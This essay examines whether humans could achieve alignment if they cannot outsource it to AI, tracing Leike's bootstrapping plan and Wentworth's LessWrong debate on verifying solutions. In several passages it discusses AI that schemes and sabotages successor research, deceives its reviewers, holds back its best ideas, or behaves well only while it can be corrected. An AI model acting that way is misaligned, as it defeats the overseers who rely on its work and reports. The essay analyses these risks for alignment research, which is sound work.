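# Can humans achieve alignment if they cannot outsource it to AI?

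## What does it mean to outsource alignment to AI?

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Nobody has a dependable way to do this yet. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the research group Apollo Research, says that the companies building the most capable models have found no clear method for training them to pursue the goals developers intend. Alignment research means finding such methods and producing evidence that they have worked. Producing that evidence is a large part of the job because a badly aligned system can behave as well under test as a well-aligned one.

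Since about 2022, some researchers have proposed giving much of the work of alignment to AI systems. Outsourcing alignment means relying on the results of alignment research done by AI systems. For example, a company outsources alignment if it releases a new model because older models rated it safe, but a researcher who has a language model draw her graphs is only delegating a chore.

In March 2023, a short exchange of comments on the web forum LessWrong raised a question about this proposal. If people could not outsource alignment research to AI because they could not tell a correct solution from an incorrect one, could they solve the problem themselves?

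### Producing a result and checking it

The question depends on the distinction between generation, which is producing a piece of work, and checking (or verification), which is telling correct work from incorrect work with an acceptably low error rate. One can be much harder than the other. For example, finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some patience, but someone who could never have found them can quickly confirm that 89 times 97 is 8,633. If all alignment research were like this, outsourcing it would be fairly safe, because people could ask AI for solutions, test each one and discard the failures.

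*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on them. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree on them.

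People can check some fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, they easily recognise a picture of a bus, even though they find it hard to specify what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise tasks" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong rather than just uncertain. Adding more reviewers does not help much on these tasks, because they tend to err in the same direction. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel. They widely accepted it on little evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up.

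Bowkis and colleagues think fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in research that makes AI more capable. Researchers improving a model's mathematics can train it, score it on a set of problems and try again. But alignment researchers can't safely deploy a very capable model to find out whether it will do something harmful, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the network. Each of these may give a precise number, but researchers still have to judge what it implies about a stronger model in a different situation.

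### The plan: each AI helps to align the next

The disputed plan goes back to "A minimal viable product for alignment", an essay that Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, published in his newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in March 2022. Leike reasoned that people might be unable to find a once-and-for-all solution. He proposed the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, and using it to work out how to align more capable systems.

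Leike thought such a system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts. It could work faster than they do and try many things in parallel, so a company short of talented researchers could use computing power to make progress on alignment. He thought it also would not need access to the open internet, or to tell people everything it knew, as long as it sometimes told them something useful. Leike also relied on checking work being easier than producing it. He found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one, and he asked what the best of a hundred or a million ideas from a future model would look like.

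One risk he saw in the plan was that a system able to speed up alignment research would be close to one that speeds up general AI progress even more. He also noted that if people cannot evaluate alignment proposals, even with AI assistance, that will hinder the adoption of proposals from humans too. This second point is close to the argument that appeared on LessWrong a year later.

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to carry out the plan. The "Superalignment" team, to be led by Leike and company co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had four years to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The introduction to AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Leike, describes the plan as first working out how to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then using it on the rest of the problem.

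*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an essay on OpenAI's plan, describes outsourcing alignment to AI as a chicken-and-egg problem. Developers need alignment before they can safely build an automated alignment researcher, but they need that researcher to achieve alignment. The proposed solution is bootstrapping, in which developers use existing methods to align a modest system, which then helps them align a slightly better one.

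Bowkis and colleagues give a more exact sketch, drawing on Leike's proposal and later ones by other researchers. Number the successive AI systems from Agent 0 upwards. At each stage many copies of Agent N work alongside human researchers on methods for aligning Agent N+1. They finish with an overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence into an estimate of how likely the next system is to be misaligned. The paper expresses this as a probability:

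P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. An AI that occasionally cheats on a test is misbehaving, but that alone is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps study Agent N+2. If Agent N+1 will do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

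The plan requires that Agent 0 not be scheming, since a scheming agent could sabotage everything built on its work. It also relies on small steps between agents, in the hope that aligning Agent N+1 is never far beyond what Agent N can do. Early on, people choose the research directions and write the safety assessment themselves, while agents run experiments and search for bad behaviour. Later, the agents invent new methods and measures and increasingly write the assessments, and people review their work much as a funding body reviews the research it has funded.

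Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI help or split a task into parts so that people can judge work they could not judge alone. In debate, for instance, AI systems criticise each other's answers and a person chooses between the answers.

### Who holds the plan in 2026

Bowkis and colleagues call automated alignment research "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence, and the large developers bear this out, with differences of emphasis.

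OpenAI states the aim most directly. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it says it wants an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment, and that it expects to have one by March 2028. It says it has reached the intermediate goal of a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to aligned, self-improving AI.

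Leike, who now works at Anthropic, still supports the plan. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) argues that people don't need to align superintelligence directly if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust to do it. Leike expects people to be able to understand what such a model does because alignment research is their own field. He also argues that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level researcher model could too. He acknowledges that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, but thinks researchers can get around the difficulty by making much of the work measurable. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that once its model Claude surpasses the best human alignment researchers, the company might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

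According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind contrasted its strategy with OpenAI's and held that automated alignment research should be a supporting tool, not the central goal. Even so, its safety team does work that outsourcing alignment to AI would need. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe research on "amplified oversight", DeepMind's term for helping weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training. They also want to align near-future models in case those models end up driving AI research.

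Some of the delegation has already happened. According to company figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and by Anthropic's rating it led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. These figures cover all of Anthropic's AI research, most of which may not concern alignment, and writing code is one of its more clearly defined parts. Review is also becoming more automated, with Anthropic's monitors flagging roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week as possibly harmful and staff reading about 50 of them. People still set the broad research directions and make the consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model.

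### Wentworth's objection: the ignorant client

The best-known case against the plan is *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* by alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023), posted in March 2023, four months before the Superalignment team was formed. It argues that the main obstacle lies with the people doing the outsourcing, and that making the AI a better expert does little to remove it.

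Wentworth opens with a comedy sketch called "The Expert", in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent. This is impossible, because at most two lines on a flat sheet can be mutually perpendicular, and a line in green ink is not red. The expert spends a minute explaining the difficulty, and the client concludes that the task is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks this happens by default when people try to outsource thinking that they could not do themselves.

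At best, the expert understands what the client needs and quietly ignores the parts of the request that make no sense. Wentworth describes three worse outcomes. The expert may deliver something that looks right to the client and hide its faults. The client and expert may each wrongly believe they have understood the other. Or a well-meaning expert may set the muddled instructions aside, do what seems most sensible, and get the client's wishes wrong. Only the first of these three outcomes involves deceit, so an honest AI would not be enough to make outsourcing safe.

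Wentworth's example from AI also involves no deceit. Somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model answers with text that would be likely to follow such a question on the internet, not with its best estimate of the future. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is only predicting text. The boss is relieved that it is not trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer. Neither notices that the answer has no particular connection with what will happen. Wentworth guessed that at least 30% of the people who hope to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, and he expected real mistakes to be subtler. The example fits the text-predicting models of early 2023 better than later ones, but his point about the boss does not depend on how the model works.

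He adds that the client in the sketch has it too easy in one respect, since a real expert is already in the room. Somebody has to find that expert, and it takes some expertise to tell experts from charlatans and from people who are confident but mistaken. With AI, the equivalent choice is which behaviour to train or prompt. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, and raters who cannot tell expert thinking about alignment from a passable imitation will sometimes reward the imitation.

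Wentworth argues that trial and error, the usual remedy for a bad product, works only if somebody can see what goes wrong. In his examples, the client doesn't notice that she has failed to get what she needs, so she can't correct the problem, and more attempts don't help.

He grants that better interfaces have some value. He retells a story about pilots of one aircraft who kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever was identical to the wing-flap lever and right beside it. A small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever solved the problem, but the designer had to know which mistake to prevent. An interface for outsourced alignment research would need a designer who understood alignment, or who worked closely with someone who did, so the shortage of expertise would remain.

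Wentworth therefore advises people who hope to outsource alignment to first learn how to align systems considerably more capable than people, rather than become skilled with present-day models. This means working on the hard parts of the problem and leaving aside tricks that most researchers expect to fail as AI improves. They need this understanding to know what to ask for, which failures to look for, and when an AI is right to tell them that their request makes no sense. He does not expect anyone to become a full expert soon, because systems that capable do not yet exist to practise on, but he thinks that understanding a little more usually makes someone a somewhat better client.

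### The exchange that followed

Jonathan Paulson, the first to challenge the argument in the comments, thought it proved far too much. He wrote that people outsource thinking all the time, and that this works because it is often easier to be confident that a job was done right than to do it. Wentworth answered that when outsourcing works, it is usually for some other reason. The person paying could have done the work themselves, wants only to keep up appearances, or is buying something so standardised that it needs little new thought.

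Paulson pointed out that no single person could design an iPhone or an airliner. Wentworth replied that the relevant test is whether the person in charge could have done any given piece of the work, down to standard parts. He guessed that Steve Jobs more or less could have.

A commenter called DirectedEvolution then argued that a non-expert can commission work of any difficulty without being such an all-round leader, if success is easy to verify, the goal is achievable, and the client can offer a reward that capable people will pursue. Many things are hard to build but easy to judge. The Apollo 11 mission took formidable engineering, for example, but anyone could see that the astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home.

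DirectedEvolution concluded from this that if alignment research cannot be outsourced to an AI, it "also can't be achieved by humans", a claim referred to here as "the implication". DirectedEvolution assumed that alignment is achievable and that anyone who achieves it will be amply rewarded, which leaves verification as the missing condition. If there is a reliable way to verify a solution, it hardly matters whether people or AI systems produce it, but if there isn't, nobody can trust a proposed solution from either. DirectedEvolution agreed with Wentworth that no such method existed at the time.

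Wentworth roughly agreed with the story up to that point. He granted that if people lack the expertise to outsource alignment to AI at a given time, they also cannot achieve alignment at that time. "But humans' expertise is not static," he added. As people understand alignment better, they can verify more and therefore outsource more. With this expertise reply, Wentworth denies that failure at one time settles what people can do later. He did not say how fast understanding would have to grow.

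DirectedEvolution replied that the point had not come across clearly, and that the real limit on aligning AI was human ability to verify the work. After considering whether people might also outsource the design of the checks, DirectedEvolution suggested dividing the field by whether people could check the work. They could already judge some alignment work, such as entries in a contest for ways to get an AI to report what it knows, where an entry written by ChatGPT could face the same scrutiny as a human one. Where there was no meaningful way to check the work, people could not delegate it to AI or to one another. The most capable researchers would first have to devise the checks, test each other's work, and make the results clear enough for less expert people to follow. Wentworth replied that he now understood what DirectedEvolution meant.

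## If people cannot outsource alignment, does it follow that they cannot achieve it?

The implication rests on three conditions for commissioning work that the client could not do. DirectedEvolution listed them in the comments on Wentworth's post as verifiable, achievable and bounty-compatible. A project is bounty-compatible if the client can announce the result they want and offer a believable reward large enough to motivate capable people.

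The Moon landing met all three conditions. DirectedEvolution imagined President Kennedy promising $500 million to any American organisation that could prove it had landed American astronauts on the Moon. The winners might have needed exceptional leadership in rocket design, but Kennedy would not. DirectedEvolution also counted the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 as easy to verify, because researchers could run a conventional trial. A vaccine is harder to judge than a Moon landing because nobody can tell whether it works by looking at it, but a trial compares vaccinated people with unvaccinated people. Someone can read the result without understanding how the vaccine works.

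Outsourcing can fail when just one condition is missing. Louis XV of France could offer plenty of money and status for a smallpox vaccine, and DirectedEvolution thought a vaccine was achievable. But there was no standard way to evaluate medical treatments at the time, so the king could not have told a working vaccine from a useless one. DirectedEvolution thought the client who wanted seven perpendicular red lines would probably recognise what she wanted when she saw it, but she could not describe it well enough for anyone to work towards it.

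Wentworth gave the example of his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid a developer to build a simple customer-tracking app. The uncle could see that the app was slow and buggy, but he could not pick out a competent developer in advance, and he could not afford to keep paying developers to build the whole app before finding out whether they were any good. DirectedEvolution thought the project failed because the uncle had paid for effort instead of results and could not say exactly what would make an app satisfactory. So a client may be able to spot a bad product and still fail to outsource, if the check comes too late or costs too much. A test that exposed a misaligned AI only after its release would also come too late.

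### The argument step by step

The central step in DirectedEvolution's argument was that it hardly matters who supplies a solution, as long as people can check it. Leike had already written in a 2022 essay that people ultimately should not care whether they reach a solution manually or by automation.

Some notation makes it easier to see what this argument assumes. Let K(t) be what people understand at time t about aligning systems more capable than themselves. A solution can come from either of two sources, people or AI. For a source s:

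- G(s, t) means that s has produced a correct solution by time t.
- C(s, K(t)) means that people with understanding K(t) can check work from s, with an acceptably low rate of error.

People can rely on a solution from s at time t only if both G(s, t) and C(s, K(t)) are true. The argument then runs as follows:

1. People can rely on a solution at time t only if some source has produced it and people with understanding K(t) can check work from that source.
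2. At time t, people cannot outsource alignment to AI.
3. They cannot outsource it because they cannot check the AI's work. The AI is capable of producing a solution, and developers can get it to try.
4. If people with understanding K(t) cannot check AI work on alignment, they cannot check human work on it either.
5. Therefore, people cannot rely on a human solution at time t.

The reasoning may be easier to follow backwards. If people could recognise a correct solution that a human researcher had found, they could also recognise the same solution if it came from an AI. So if an AI could find it, and developers could get the AI to try, people could have outsourced the work.

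If outsourcing alignment had failed because the AI was too weak, it would not follow that people cannot achieve it. Computers in the early 1990s were too weak to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but Andrew Wiles proved it and other mathematicians checked his work.

It also would not follow that people cannot achieve alignment if they could check the AI's work but could not get it to do its best. DirectedEvolution allowed for this, noting that people and AI systems may differ in how easily others can motivate them. If an AI held back its best ideas, people who could check its work perfectly would reject everything it gave them and still have no solution.

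The remaining assumption is that research is equally hard to check whether people or AI produced it. An editor who catches a reporter's honest mistakes may still miss an invented interview. If an AI's errors are more like the invented interview, people might be able to check human research but not AI research. They could then achieve alignment themselves even if they could not outsource it. The argument only needs to assume, though, that AI research is no harder to check than human research.

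People might hope to get around their own lack of understanding by having AI design the checks. DirectedEvolution suggested that people who cannot yet verify an AI system directly can still judge some proposals for verifying one. As a small demonstration, DirectedEvolution pasted about eight paragraphs of an alignment problem into ChatGPT, asked for solutions, and then asked how a misaligned system might defeat them. One of ChatGPT's solutions was to train the system to explain its actions, and its objection was that the explanations could be plausible but false. DirectedEvolution did not think the solutions or the objections were new.

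Wentworth replied by imagining the client with the red lines trying this. Instead of studying lines and colour, she hires someone to work out how to check a drawing, and tells herself she will check that person's plan. He thought she would do better to draw some lines on a piece of paper. DirectedEvolution agreed that she would judge a drawing more accurately than a plan for judging drawings, but pointed out that alignment has no equivalent of just looking. Bad solutions can seem intuitively compelling. If an AI designs a check, that check is also AI work, and people must understand enough to judge it. However many layers of checks they add, they must still be able to judge the last one.

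### Not yet, or never?

The argument does not show that people who cannot outsource alignment now will never achieve it, because every step concerns a single time t. K(t) can change, so people may be unable to check a solution today but able to check it in ten years. In medicine, for example, Louis XV had no way to evaluate a vaccine, but by 2020 researchers knew how to run a trial.

Wentworth's reply about expertise answers the implication well in this form, but DirectedEvolution does not seem to have meant it that way. In the follow-up comment, DirectedEvolution wrote that if people can find ways to verify alignment at all, they should expect those ways to come from human research, at least for now.

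The implication could also mean that if people will never be able to check a solution, they will never reliably achieve alignment. This version holds, because if C(s, K(t)) is false for both sources at every time t, people can never rely on a solution. Wentworth's expertise reply does not affect it, because that reply depends on people eventually learning enough for C(s, K(t)) to become true.

The reply also implies that people who become able to solve alignment themselves could hand the work to a capable and willing AI, provided AI work is no harder to check than their own. Once they have learned enough to recognise a correct solution of their own, they can recognise an AI's as well. Growing expertise therefore makes it possible to rely on both people and AI.

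People might even be able to delegate alignment before they could solve it themselves. If recognising a correct solution takes less understanding than producing one, people who study alignment will reach a stage where they can check a solution that they could not have found. A capable AI could then find it for them. If both take the same understanding, people can only outsource work that they could have done themselves, so AI saves them time but they still need to understand the problem.

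Leike's plan relies on a gap between these levels, because people may not be able to reach K_find. The plan requires people to recognise a good proposal, possibly with help from AI they trust. His essay explains that they do not need to have fundamentally new ideas about alignment by themselves. The size of the gap depends on how much easier it is to check alignment research than to do it.

### Achieving alignment and knowing it

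DirectedEvolution concluded that humans could not achieve alignment, but the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that they could not trust a proposed solution. Someone who cannot tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones may still pick only edible ones, but would have no good reason to believe they were safe. A developer could likewise build an aligned AI by luck, using a method that nobody could check.

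How much luck the developer needs depends on how good the check is and how often the source is right. Suppose that a fraction p of the solutions from some source are correct. Reviewers accept a fraction a of the correct solutions and a fraction b of the incorrect ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an accepted solution is correct is:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

For example, suppose one solution in ten is correct. If reviewers accept 90% of the correct solutions and 10% of the incorrect ones, an accepted solution has a 50% chance of being correct. If they accept half of each, their approval adds no information and the chance remains 10%.

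The source of a solution can matter in two ways. An AI might be right more or less often than a human researcher, which would change p, and its mistakes might be harder to spot, which would raise b. If reviewers in the example accepted 45% of the incorrect solutions instead of 10%, the chance that an accepted solution was correct would fall from 50% to about 18%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why reviewers need to be good at rejecting incorrect work as well as approving correct work.

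Donald Hobson, another commenter, suspected that the exact level of human understanding matters less than which expert people summon. This amounts to betting that p is high. If nearly everything the AI proposes is correct, people will do well even with a poor check. But they would need some reason to believe that p was high, which brings back Wentworth's problem of telling experts from charlatans. A developer who couldn't tell them apart could choose the right AI only by luck.

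People can know that they have achieved alignment without a permanent guarantee. By the standard in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, people can have solved the problem without being confident that their solutions will scale to the most intelligent AI physically possible. The essay also avoids a much lower standard, by which it would be enough to build an AI that could do one very advanced task with a less than 50% chance of killing everyone. A check could therefore support a claim of success without covering every system that anyone might build.

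### Would the same ignorance doom both plans?

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made an argument similar to DirectedEvolution's, but used it as an objection to Wentworth's post. He had assumed that the post was comparing Plan A, in which humans solve alignment, with Plan B, in which they outsource it to AI. If people are too incompetent to recognise a good idea, he wrote, then "both plans are doomed", so their incompetence is no argument for Plan A. Byrnes still preferred Plan A for other reasons.

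Wentworth answered that people who want to outsource alignment are usually trying to avoid the hard problems, so they have usually not tried to understand them deeply. So K(t) depends on which plan people have been following. A researcher who has spent five years on the hard parts of alignment can probably check more than one who has spent five years waiting for a better AI.

This is only a partial answer, because for any fixed level of understanding, Byrnes is right that failing to recognise good ideas is a problem for both plans. Wentworth gives people a reason to study alignment, but they could study it and then outsource it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, told Wentworth that his description of outsourcers was wrong in at least one case. Karnofsky wanted people to do alignment research now, partly so they would be better placed to automate it later,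 and he thought many human-level AIs might substitute for the extra time that today's researchers would otherwise need. Wentworth called him a good role model and hoped more people would follow his example.

James Payor, another commenter, complained that people with no solid approach to Plan A were using Plan B to justify accelerating dangerous technology. His complaint is a serious criticism of those people if it is true, but like Wentworth's answer, it is about how people behave when they expect to outsource alignment. A more careful developer could outsource it without behaving that way.

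### Recognising a solution and getting one

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who later reviewed the post, thought Wentworth had not been charitable enough to the plans he criticised. Their supporters rely mainly on the principle that it is easier to validate an idea than to generate it, and she did not think he had fully engaged with this. Kosoy argued that if the principle were mostly false, the world would be peculiar. Marketplaces of ideas would not work at all, and even someone who had fully solved alignment would fail to convince most of the relevant people, doing no better than someone with an incorrect solution. She did not think we live in such a world.

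Kosoy's example also bears on whether people can check their own work more easily than an AI's. A researcher who had solved alignment might trust her solution because she remembered how she arrived at it, but reject an identical one from an AI because she had no such memory of its reasoning. However, she probably does not run an AI company, so she would have to persuade the people who train and release the models. They would have no memory of her reasoning either, so her solution would be somebody else's research to them, much as an AI's would be.

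It therefore matters whose understanding K(t) represents. If it represents the best researcher's understanding, people might have a solution that they never use. If it represents the understanding of everyone who decides whether to release a model, people can use a solution only when the case for it is clear to those who could not have found it.

A company could get around this requirement, for example by trusting the researcher's record and adopting her correct solution without following her argument. But the same trust could lead it to adopt an incorrect solution. Kosoy worried about a reckless and overconfident company that believes it cares about alignment. Such a company could consult its AI about alignment and then carry out the reckless and overconfident plans that the AI suggested.

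She thought outsourcing might still somewhat help a developer who was cautious enough to take small steps, think at length about the AI's proposals, and have strong guardrails against superhuman deception. She said nobody yet knew how to build such guardrails. The principle that checking is easier than doing may also help people less in alignment than in other fields. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* warns that the advantage might be small.

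A commenter called aysja read Wentworth's argument differently, as saying that people who are not experts in alignment will not get a good solution by outsourcing. On this reading, Wentworth was not claiming that they would fail to recognise a good solution if somebody proposed one. The problem would then be with G(AI, t), not C(AI, K(t)). Outsourcing would fail for a reason other than a lack of checking, so it would not follow that people cannot achieve alignment.

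One reason to think people might achieve alignment even if they cannot outsource it is that outsourcing requires them to ask the right questions at the start. Aysja, recalling an earlier post by Wentworth, noted that outsourcing does not really work before a field has settled on its basic questions and methods, because people cannot specify what they want. Human researchers start with the same uncertainty, but they can revise the question as they work, whereas a client who gets a good answer to the wrong question may never discover the mistake.

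Aysja also thought that recognising a good solution could be hard, especially when it came from a very capable system. Such a system could exploit anything that people did not understand or know how to measure. For example, its theory of how to interpret a model's internal workings might leave out something people would need to detect deception.

Plans to outsource alignment therefore seemed to aysja to depend on a narrow range of AI capability. The AI must be smart enough to solve novel scientific problems, but not smart enough to deceive people successfully if it tried. Let c be the AI's capability, g the lowest level at which it can do the research, and d the level at which it could deceive the people checking it. The plan then requires:

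g ≤ c < d

Aysja was not sure that this range exists. If d is below g, any AI that can do the research can also deceive its reviewers. People might still achieve alignment without ever being able to outsource it, because human researchers could check each other's work more reliably than they could check an AI's.

Growing expertise might raise d and so widen the range, since people who understand more should be harder to fool. An AI above d could also be useful if it were honest, but people would need to know that it was, and they could not learn this just by reading its research.

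### The premises that remain

Whether people who cannot outsource alignment also cannot achieve it depends mostly on empirical facts about alignment research. The most doubtful assumption behind this inference is that AI work is no harder to check than human work. If AI work is harder to check, people might fail to outsource alignment and still achieve it themselves.

It is also uncertain whether people can check alignment research that they could not have done themselves. If they can, they may be able to delegate the problem well before they could solve it. DirectedEvolution thought a non-expert could outsource any achievable task by dividing it into parts that could each be verified and rewarded with a bounty, so people may be able to check some parts of alignment long before others.

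The expertise reply holds only if studying alignment improves people's ability to judge solutions, and not just their confidence in their judgements. It also requires people to learn enough before developers build the systems that need the solution.

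## Can people check work they could not have done themselves?

Most people depend on work they could not have done themselves, and this usually turns out well. Paulson and Wentworth disagreed about why. Paulson thought it was because people can check the work, which he believed was often easier than doing it.

Paulson expected alignment to be similar. He granted that a random layperson would struggle to judge an AI's ideas about it, but the people who would use those ideas are AI researchers and engineers. They already read other laboratories' papers, which may be irrelevant, wrong or even malicious, and still find ideas in them that they would have had a hard time coming up with.

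Wentworth thought that clients' own checks explained few of these successes, and gave more credit to standardisation. When a client buys something standardised, such as a simple will, other experts can notice bad work even if she can't. Placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have at least a rough idea of which treatments should work. Alignment researchers, by contrast, still disagree about which methods will work on systems more capable than people, so a client can't count on them to notice each other's mistakes.

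### Companies whose leaders could not do the work

Paulson's examples included the iPhone, airliners and Tesla, whose cars Elon Musk could not make from scratch. Wentworth expected nearly everything Tesla does to be standardised, done badly, or something Musk basically knows how to do. He thought that Tim Cook, unlike Steve Jobs, could not have done each piece of the work on an iPhone, and that this was a major reason Apple had not produced anything as important since Cook took over. Boeing has no equivalent of Jobs or Musk, so he expected its planes to be "wildly suboptimal all over the place".

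These guesses are hard to test. Wentworth infers that Boeing's planes are poor from the company's lack of an all-round expert, and he offers no separate evidence about the planes. His guess also fits Paulson's view fairly well, since a plane can be far from the best possible and still carry its passengers safely. Wentworth expected mild failures to be more common than total ones, which is reassuring only if mediocre alignment research can still work.

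Nobody at Boeing could check a whole plane alone, so the company divides the checking. Engineers who understand wings check the wings, others check the engines, and test pilots fly the plane before any passenger does. A company could organise alignment research this way if it had people qualified to check every part that matters, and some safe equivalent of a test flight.

Simon Fischer, another commenter, thought that almost all software development supported Paulson, because a client asks for a feature and then clicks around to see whether it works. Wentworth answered with the example of his uncle's app, and added that his uncle probably did not realise how much better a competent developer could have made it. Wentworth also said that at the companies he knew that produced noticeably good software, most managers had been software engineers. Fischer replied that running out of money before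 finding a good developer was a practical problem, and too narrow to support Wentworth's general claim.

Fischer seems right about the faults the uncle could see. But an app can also have faults that don't show up when someone clicks around, such as a security hole that exposes customers' addresses. The uncle could use the app for years without learning about the hole, and a competitor's app without it would look no better to him.

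### Buyers who cannot judge what they are buying

Louis XV died of smallpox in 1774, the same year that a dairy farmer immunised his wife and children with cowpox, as Wentworth points out in a 2020 essay, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. The king had thousands of healers to choose from, all claiming to offer some protection against smallpox.

A trial could have identified the real solution, and the king could have afforded a trial if anyone at court had thought of it. So knowing how to check a treatment is different from knowing how to invent one. Wentworth's example shows that people can also lack the knowledge to check, and that having money doesn't guarantee they will get it.

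The essayist and investor Paul Graham called a similar difficulty the design paradox. A company that wants beautiful products might try to hire a great designer, but managers with bad taste can't recognise one from a portfolio. Graham thought awards wouldn't help them much either, because fashion and connections decide most awards. He blamed the ugliness of American cars on the bad taste of the people who ran the car companies. Even this example is hard to judge from outside, because car makers must also meet fuel economy and crash safety targets, and a critic who knows little about these may mistake a constraint for bad taste.

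In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
- whether further experts agree
- what others say about the two experts' competence, for example through qualifications
- signs of bias or self-interest
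- each expert's track record

A novice can use some of this evidence without understanding the subject. She may notice that one expert keeps leaving a strong objection unanswered, although that expert may just be a worse debater. Agreement among further experts adds little evidence if they are only repeating the first. A track record is often the best evidence, because a claim she can't assess when an expert makes it may become easy to assess later. In Goldman's example, a novice who has no idea how astronomers predict an eclipse can still check the prediction by looking at the sky on the day.

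Nobody has a track record of aligning systems more capable than people. The commenter Dalcy suggested using the history of science as a substitute. Developers could train an AI only on material from before Claude Shannon's work on information theory, give it the problems that led to that work, and see whether it arrived at something equivalent. People could judge its answer much more easily because they already know what a good one looks like. Dalcy doubted that there were enough well-documented breakthroughs to do this properly, or that success on old problems would carry over to new ones.

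The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" in 1973 for goods whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same after recovering whether or not the appendix was diseased, so she never learns whether she needed the surgery. Some qualities of a product can be easier to judge than others. Wentworth has pointed out that anyone can tell whether a chair is fit to sit on, but someone whose neck gets sore hours after using a badly placed chair and screen may not work out why.

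In a 2006 survey of the theory, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer found that markets for credence goods can work well, under some further assumptions, if sellers are liable when a treatment fails. Liability works only if the failure eventually comes to light and the seller can make up for it. A scheming AI might behave well for as long as people could still correct it, and no payment would make up for a catastrophe.

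### What P and NP say about checking

Fischer thought Wentworth's original claim about outsourcing would prove that P = NP, which means that problems whose solutions are quick to check are also quick to solve. Whether this is true is the best-known open question in computer science.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a fast checking procedure V such that, for every input x:

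the answer for x is yes ⇔ there is a short w for which V(x, w) accepts

For example, suppose a university wants to fit 50 exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. Here x is the list of exams and students, and w is a timetable. Anyone can check a timetable by going through the students one at a time. But there are 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) ways to assign the exams, and nobody knows a method that finds a workable timetable quickly in every large case.

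Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some solutions are much harder to find than to check. Nobody has proved it, and experts could be wrong about the size of the gap. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long one such search must take. Even if the disproof is correct, P could still differ from NP.

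Wentworth objected that people choose their examples from NP, and a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check. The conjecture is therefore that some problems with easily checked solutions are harder to solve than to check, which he called a rather less impressive claim. It doesn't establish whether solutions to alignment are easy to check.

Many ordinary tasks also lack a procedure V. One of Wentworth's examples is choosing the fridge that best fits his own long-term values. He could not write down a test for this, however much computing power he had, and he could not judge a supposed proof because he would not know whether the proof described his values correctly. In another example, 100 workers each build one part of a product that fails if any part is faulty. When the product fails, the man who built the backup yellow connector still cannot tell whether he built it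 correctly.

### Programs that obviously stop

Wentworth also gave an example in which generating is easier than checking. Some computer programs halt, or finish, and others run forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

The two tasks in this example are not quite comparable, because the writer picks one convenient program while the checker must handle every possible program. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare tasks that match more closely. They define analysis as finding true assertions about a program, and verification as checking supplied assertions. They prove a precise version of the popular belief that analysis is harder. They also prove a form of Rice's theorem,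 which rules out a perfect general method for either task.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, responded to the halting example by arguing that a client who asks for a program that halts can send back any program he can't make sense of and ask for another. Christiano compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Confirming that a 6.000001-inch pile is tall enough would take very precise instruments, but the client could just ask for a taller one.

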